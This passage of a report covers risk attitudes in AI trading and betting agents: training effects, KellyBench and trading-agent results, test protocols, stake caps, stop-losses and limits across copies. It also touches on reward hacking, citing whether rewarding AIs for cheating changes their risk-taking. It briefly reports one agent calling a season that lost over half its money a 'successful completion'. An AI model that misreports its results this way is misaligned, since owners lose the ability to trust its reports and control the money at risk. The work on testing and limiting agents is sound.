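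Thornley and MacAskill discuss one possible explanation, that a model learns from its training examples what kind of character it is supposed to have. A person who gives reckless advice to someone asking for help is probably careless or malicious, but a decent person may like long odds when choosing between lotteries.

The 2025 comparison of training methods gives some support for this distinction. The study used DPO to make models risk-seeking in lotteries, then gave them a questionnaire about several kinds of risk. The models became much bolder about financial risks, but their answers about ethical, social and health risks changed less. So the harm in the advice may matter more than the appetite for risk, although the questionnaire didn't test for deception or malice.

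Developers who fine-tune on profitable records face this problem in practice. If an agent persuades a client to make a reckless investment that happens to pay off, a filter based on profit will keep the conversation as a good example. The developer should remove such conversations even if the client made money.

### Rewarding results again afterwards

Many developers will want to keep training an agent on its results after giving it a cautious attitude, but there is little direct evidence on whether the attitude would survive that training. Thornley and MacAskill say researchers should study a related question, whether rewarding AIs for cheating on tasks makes them less risk-averse. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that future work combine character training with reinforcement learning.

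Some indirect evidence is encouraging. Ouyang and colleagues found that the caution produced by safety training persisted under prompts meant to counter it. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that six models playing poker each had a fairly stable style. GPT-5.4 chose to play about 45% of its hands against copies of itself, while the three most cautious models played 18% to 23%. Most models kept their style against different opponents, and most became more careful when they had fewer chips.

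But the models' weights were fixed during those games, and training on results would change them. At mixed tables, GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most cautious model, won 8%. Hands won aren't the same as profit, but a developer who rewarded them would be rewarding boldness and might make the models bolder.

The coin shows how quickly a small amount of remaining recklessness could spread. Suppose cautious training leaves a model that stakes 25% in 99% of its attempts and everything in the other 1%. The developer then repeatedly takes 16 ten-round attempts, keeps the one with the most money, and trains the model to imitate the winners:

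| Rounds of training on winners | Share of attempts that stake everything |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 49% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 6 | 95% |

This assumes the model copies the winners' proportions exactly, which real training won't do. Still, a model that starts out 99% cautious is mostly reckless after five rounds. Mixing in examples of the original attitude only partly solves the problem. If half the training data in every round is examples of staking 25%, the reckless share still rises to about 31% before it levels off.

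A better method is the remedy described earlier for best-of-n training, which ranks each stake by its average growth over many simulated tosses. Further training then strengthens the cautious attitude.

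## Testing a tuned agent and capping what it can lose

A developer can test whether an agent goes broke, however it was tuned, by letting it make a long series of bets with one bankroll. *KellyBench*, which General Reasoning published in April 2026, does this with football. Each agent bets through the 120 matchdays of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, at odds that real bookmakers offered. It starts with decades of past results and player statistics, writes its own code to predict matches, and gets new results after every matchday. It has to bet at least once each matchday, though a penny is enough. Its reward is the change in the logarithm of its bankroll.

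Five models played the season five times each:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −8% | +34% | −33% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11% | +22% | −45% | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | −52% | −14% | −100% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66% | +34% | −100% | 3 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −90% | −78% | −100% | 2 of 5 |

Every model lost money on average. Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 went bankrupt.

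The agents lost money mainly because every model's forecasts were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds, but bad staking often made the losses worse. Kelly staking came up in nearly every model's reasoning, yet in 7 of the 25 runs the agent wrote Kelly code and never used it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter Kelly but then got stuck on formatting errors, and one garbled command put 98% of its bankroll on a single match.

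Using the formula didn't help when the probabilities were wrong. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40% chance of beating the champions, Manchester City. The odds implied 12.5%. Quarter Kelly turned the 40% into a stake of nearly 8% of the bankroll, which was lost when Burnley lost the match. The bookmaker's figure would have given a stake of zero.

### How the summary changes the verdict

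A developer who compares best runs would choose Gemini 3.1 Pro over Claude Opus 4.6, even though Claude's average is much better. The medians are even further apart, at about −14% for Claude and −100% for Gemini, because three of Gemini's five runs lost everything.

Under the logarithmic reward, a single bankrupt run makes a model's average minus infinity, so GLM-5, with one bankruptcy, scores the same as Gemini, with three. A useful summary therefore separately reports the share of runs that went bankrupt.

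Five runs are too few to rank the two leading models. The first version of the test used three runs per model, and AI Directory reported average losses of 11% for Claude and 13.6% for GPT-5.4. With five runs, GPT-5.4 did better than Claude. Five runs without a bankruptcy also don't show that either model is safe, since they can't rule out a 45% chance of ruin per run.

### Did adapting help?

The runs in which the agent kept updating its approach lost 11% on average. Those that adapted partly lost 50%, and those that never adapted lost 70%. This looks like a strong argument for letting agents learn during the season, but there are other explanations:

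- Nobody assigned runs to adapt or not. GPT-5.4 and Claude did most of the adapting, and they may have lost less because they were better models in other ways.
- An agent that went bankrupt early, or couldn't get its commands to work, had less chance to adapt.
- Some of the adapting consisted of betting less. One GPT-5.4 agent concluded that it couldn't beat the odds and bet pennies on 60% of matchdays, which raises the return of any agent that is losing money.

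Individual runs give mixed evidence on whether adapting to results helps. The only Gemini agent that retrained its prediction model on new results made 34%, while the other four lost 91% on average. But Claude's most profitable agent changed nothing all season, staking quarter Kelly with a cap of 8% of the bankroll. Another GPT-5.4 agent used a small-scale form of outcome-driven tuning, tracking the past returns of four betting rules and switching to whichever was ahead. It lost 33%, the worst result of that model's five runs.

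A proper test would use one model, let it adapt in half the runs, chosen at random, and prevent it in the other half.

### What one season can't show

The bookmakers' margin in this test was about 5.3%, so an agent with no edge should expect to lose. Suppose it stakes 5% of its bankroll each matchday on an outcome with an even chance, and a win earns 90p profit per pound staked. After 120 matchdays, it will have lost 26% of its bankroll on average, and the median loss will be 35%. Some of the losses in the table therefore come from betting too much without an edge.

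A single season is also short. General Reasoning gave the same task to a person with two years' experience of modelling football, who made 5% from 39 bets. That person's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money over those bets.

Newer models have replaced all five, so the table isn't a guide to what current agents can do. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested some later models on share trading, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Across 91 runs of six models, none had a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. These models were small and mid-sized, so the strongest agents of late 2026 might do better.

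### More runs and more markets

Wang ran the agents through three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and most of 2026. Two runs of the same model in the same period differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. In 2026, the best and worst models' averages differed by only 8.7 points.

A developer can use these figures to plan a test. If the variation due to luck is roughly normally distributed, an average gap of 5.2 points means a single run has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Detecting a 3-point difference between two versions of an agent, at two standard errors, then takes about 19 runs of each version.

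Running an agent more times in the same market is no substitute for testing it in different markets. When Kim and colleagues ran their fixed-instruction agent repeatedly on the same month, its returns had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.6 points, far less than the gap between its good and bad months.

The 2020 crash also showed that Wang's agents sold low and bought back late, which would not have shown up in a test without a crash. At the market's peak in February, the agents had 69% of their money in shares on average. At its low in March they had 14%, and by the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were only back to 42%.

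In a live test, the model can't have learned the outcome in training, but the same days can't be rerun. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested four agent designs on five models for two months, trading two stocks and two cryptocurrencies, and reported volatility, drawdown and Sharpe ratios. It concludes that the agent's design matters more than the model. Its results for Tesla shares give some reason for doubt, because the same design returned 41% with GPT-4.1 and 11% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

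The GPT-4.1 agent's Sharpe ratio was 6.47, compared with 6.00 for holding the shares. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over two months has a standard deviation of about 2.4 from luck alone, so that lead could easily be chance. The agents also chose only whether to buy, sell or hold, so the test doesn't show how much they would have staked.

The choice of market can matter as much as the choice of agent. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models bet real money on future events on two exchanges at the same time. On average, they lost 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket.

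### Testing an agent that keeps changing

A test result applies to the version of the agent that took the test. If the agent rewrites its own memory or instructions, the result can be out of date within a week.

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) freeze a trading agent after each of five updates. They test a read-only copy of each version on the same unseen tasks and compare it with an agent that never updates. They also test the updated agent with its new memory switched off, to check whether the memory made the difference.

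One use of this is to measure forgetting. The agent learns one kind of task, updates itself on three unrelated kinds, then retakes the original test. Most of the methods that Lin and colleagues tried lost no more of the original skill than an agent that never updated. For SkillOpt, a method that revises a written set of skills, the average loss was 0.53 points larger, and the loss in its worst tenth of cases was 5.2 points larger. A tenth of 5.2 is 0.52, so nearly all the extra forgetting came from those cases. A developer who tried the update only once would probably have missed the extra forgetting.

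No method adapted reliably when the rules of the market changed. This is a serious problem for an agent that updates itself mainly to keep up with a changing market.

Replaying old decisions is a cheaper check. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes Steward, a trading system that proposes changes to its own prompts every quarter. Steward stores the exact input to nearly every decision, so the researchers can run old inputs through the prompt before and after a change. They also rerun the unchanged prompt to see how much its answers vary by chance. One proposed rule, meant to shrink purchases made against a warning, had no measurable effect. A later rule produced the intended behaviour in 5 of 20 replays where it applied and in none where it didn't. That second check cost about $16. A replay like this shows whether an update changes decisions,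 but not whether the new decisions make money.

### A test protocol

Before deploying a tuned agent, a developer can take these steps:

1. Set the pass mark in advance, as a minimum bankroll, a number of rounds and a tolerated chance of falling below that minimum. If the tolerated chance is 5%, the agent needs 59 independent runs without a failure to pass with 95% confidence. At roughly $2,000 a run, the price that *KellyBench* gives for GPT-5.4, that comes to about $118,000. A developer who can't afford this can record the returns from a few full runs and resample them thousands of times, but the resampled runs will contain no loss larger than those in the originals.

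2. Use several different markets, with at least one crash, and charge realistic trading costs. Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of 80 trading-agent studies reported explicit costs.

3. Count every run that starts, including those that go bankrupt, stall or quit. General Reasoning left three further models out of its main results because they struggled to finish the season. That is reasonable when comparing models, but an owner whose agent stalls with money at stake still has to bear the loss.

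4. Report the share of runs that failed, the median, the worst run and the largest drawdown alongside the average. Take these figures from the account, not from the agent. One GLM-5 agent described a season in which it had lost more than half its money as a "successful completion".

5. Add shocks. Xue runs trading agents with high costs, few buyers and sellers, slow orders and fragile prices. A developer should also try an overnight price fall larger than any in the record, and faults such as garbled commands or missing data. In *LiveOption* (2026), a test of option trading, hiding the agents' current holdings from them roughly trebled their average maximum drawdown.

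6. Repeat the test after every update, giving the old and new versions the same cases. Keep some cases unused for a final check, because a developer who tries many updates will probably find one that passes by luck.

### A maximum stake

Even a careful test can miss the situation that ruins the agent, so the owner also needs limits that hold when the agent is wrong. A limit in the prompt can help. When Wang told a GPT-5.6 Luna agent to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share it held in stocks dropped by 30 percentage points on average and its maximum drawdown by 9.4 points. But a prompt works only as long as the agent follows it and nobody rewrites it. In Steward, ordinary code checks every order before it reaches the broker, and the system's proposals for changing itself can't change that code.

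The simplest limit is a cap on each stake. In the football test, an agent could bet anything up to its whole bankroll. A cap of 5% of the bankroll would have cut Kimi K2.5's accidental bet from about £114,000 to under £6,000.

A cap on each bet doesn't limit the total at risk. One Gemini agent placed 13 bets on the same matchday, each about 3% of its bankroll and together 38%, and it never recovered. The owner therefore also needs a cap on the total at risk at any one time, and another on bets likely to lose together. Steward, for example, blocks purchases that would put more than 20% of the account in one stock, 40% in one sector or 90% in the market overall.

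The caps should apply to the most that a position could lose, not to what it cost. For an agent that sells options, these amounts can be very different. The code also has to read the bankroll from the live account. The profitable Gemini agent calculated its stakes from a fixed £200, whatever its actual balance. This did no harm while it was winning, but in a losing run the stakes would have become a growing share of what was left.

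If an agent keeps making bad bets, a cap only slows its losses, which gives someone time to notice.

### A loss at which trading stops

A stop-loss rule ends trading, or sells a holding, once losses reach a set level. It prevents a long decline and stops the agent from chasing its losses.

Feng and colleagues tested Steward's stops and caps on share prices from 2015 to 2026, without any language model. They used 50 sets of random purchases, and the limits reduced the maximum drawdown in every one, lowering the median from 37% to 28%. With a strategy of buying recent winners, the limits reduced the maximum drawdown from 61% to 33%. When shares in chipmakers dropped sharply in the summer of 2026, that strategy still lost 27% with all the limits in place.

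Steward itself lost only 0.3% in that period, during 102 trading days on a practice account with live prices. The limits did little to keep the loss small, because the agents had already sold their chip shares in May. The emergency rule that sells everything after a 3% daily loss never triggered, so the live run didn't test it.

The most dangerous way a stop can fail is for the price to jump past it, for example overnight, so that the share sells far below the intended level. Steward sizes each purchase so that hitting the stop would cost at most 0.5% of the account. With a stop 5% below the purchase price, it can put 10% of the account into a share. If the share opens 40% lower the next morning, the account loses 4%, eight times the intended maximum. A stop only 2.5% below would allow a 20% holding, and the same fall would cost 8%. The tighter stop therefore leaves the account more exposed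 to a jump, even though it looks more cautious. Steward limits this problem by widening stops that are very close to the price. When the price jumps past the stop, only the cap on the size of the holding still limits the loss.

Even without jumps, a bankroll can overshoot its floor. An agent that stakes 25% on the coin loses 10% of its bankroll with each tails. Suppose it starts with $100 and has orders to stop at $70. Four tails in a row leave it with $65.61. To guarantee at least $70, it has to stop at

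70 / (1 − 0.10) = $77.78.

In general, the stopping point is the floor divided by one minus the largest share of the bankroll that a single round can take.

An agent with a daily loss limit also needs a limit on total losses. An agent that loses 2.9% every day never triggers a 3% daily stop, but it will have lost 44% after 20 days. The owner should count losses across restarts, because restarting the agent with fresh money after each stop could otherwise let losses exceed the total limit.

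Even when stops work, they will shut down some good agents, and they can make an agent sell at the bottom, as Wang's agents did by choice in 2020.

### A limit across all copies

Copies of an agent can each obey their own limits and together still bet too much on one outcome. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 agents, all running on the same model, that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in a market of 12 tokens. Their users gave them different instructions, but agents like these could still make many of the same bets.

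An owner running many copies of an agent can keep one central record of what the copies have at risk in total and refuse any order that would take that total over a limit. This keeps a mistake that all the copies share from costing more than the owner can bear.

The record has to reserve the money before it approves an order. Otherwise, if two copies that share a $25 limit check it at the same moment, both see that none of it has been used, and each stakes $25. The record also has to recognise the same bet under different names. A bet on Manchester City to win and a bet against Burnley are nearly the same, and so are a share index and a fund that tracks it.

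A central limit doesn't cover copies that belong to someone else. If thousands of other people's agents hold the same token and all try to sell at once, the price may collapse before any of them can sell.

### Raising limits slowly and cutting them quickly

Some owners will want the limits to respond to results. A cautious way is to lower a limit at once after bad results but raise it only in small steps after good ones. Suppose the maximum stake starts at 5% and can rise by a tenth of its current value at each review. It then takes 17 good reviews to reach 25%, so one lucky run can't raise the limit much. If a review goes badly, the owner halves the limit straight away.

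This rule can make a good agent too cautious. One halving takes eight increases to undo, so the limit shrinks over time if more than about 12% of reviews go badly. An agent that stakes a quarter of its bankroll on the coin loses money in 38% of ten-round windows. If the owner halved the limit after each of those, it would shrink towards zero even though the agent was betting correctly. The owner should therefore cut the limit only after something that rarely happens to a sound agent, such as a broken rule or a drawdown far larger than the tests produced.

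An agent that collects small gains while risking a rare large loss causes the opposite problem, because it passes every review until the loss happens. After 30 good reviews, its limit would be 17 times its starting level. A limit that rises slowly therefore needs a fixed ceiling, which the owner sets from the largest loss they could survive and does not raise because of profits.
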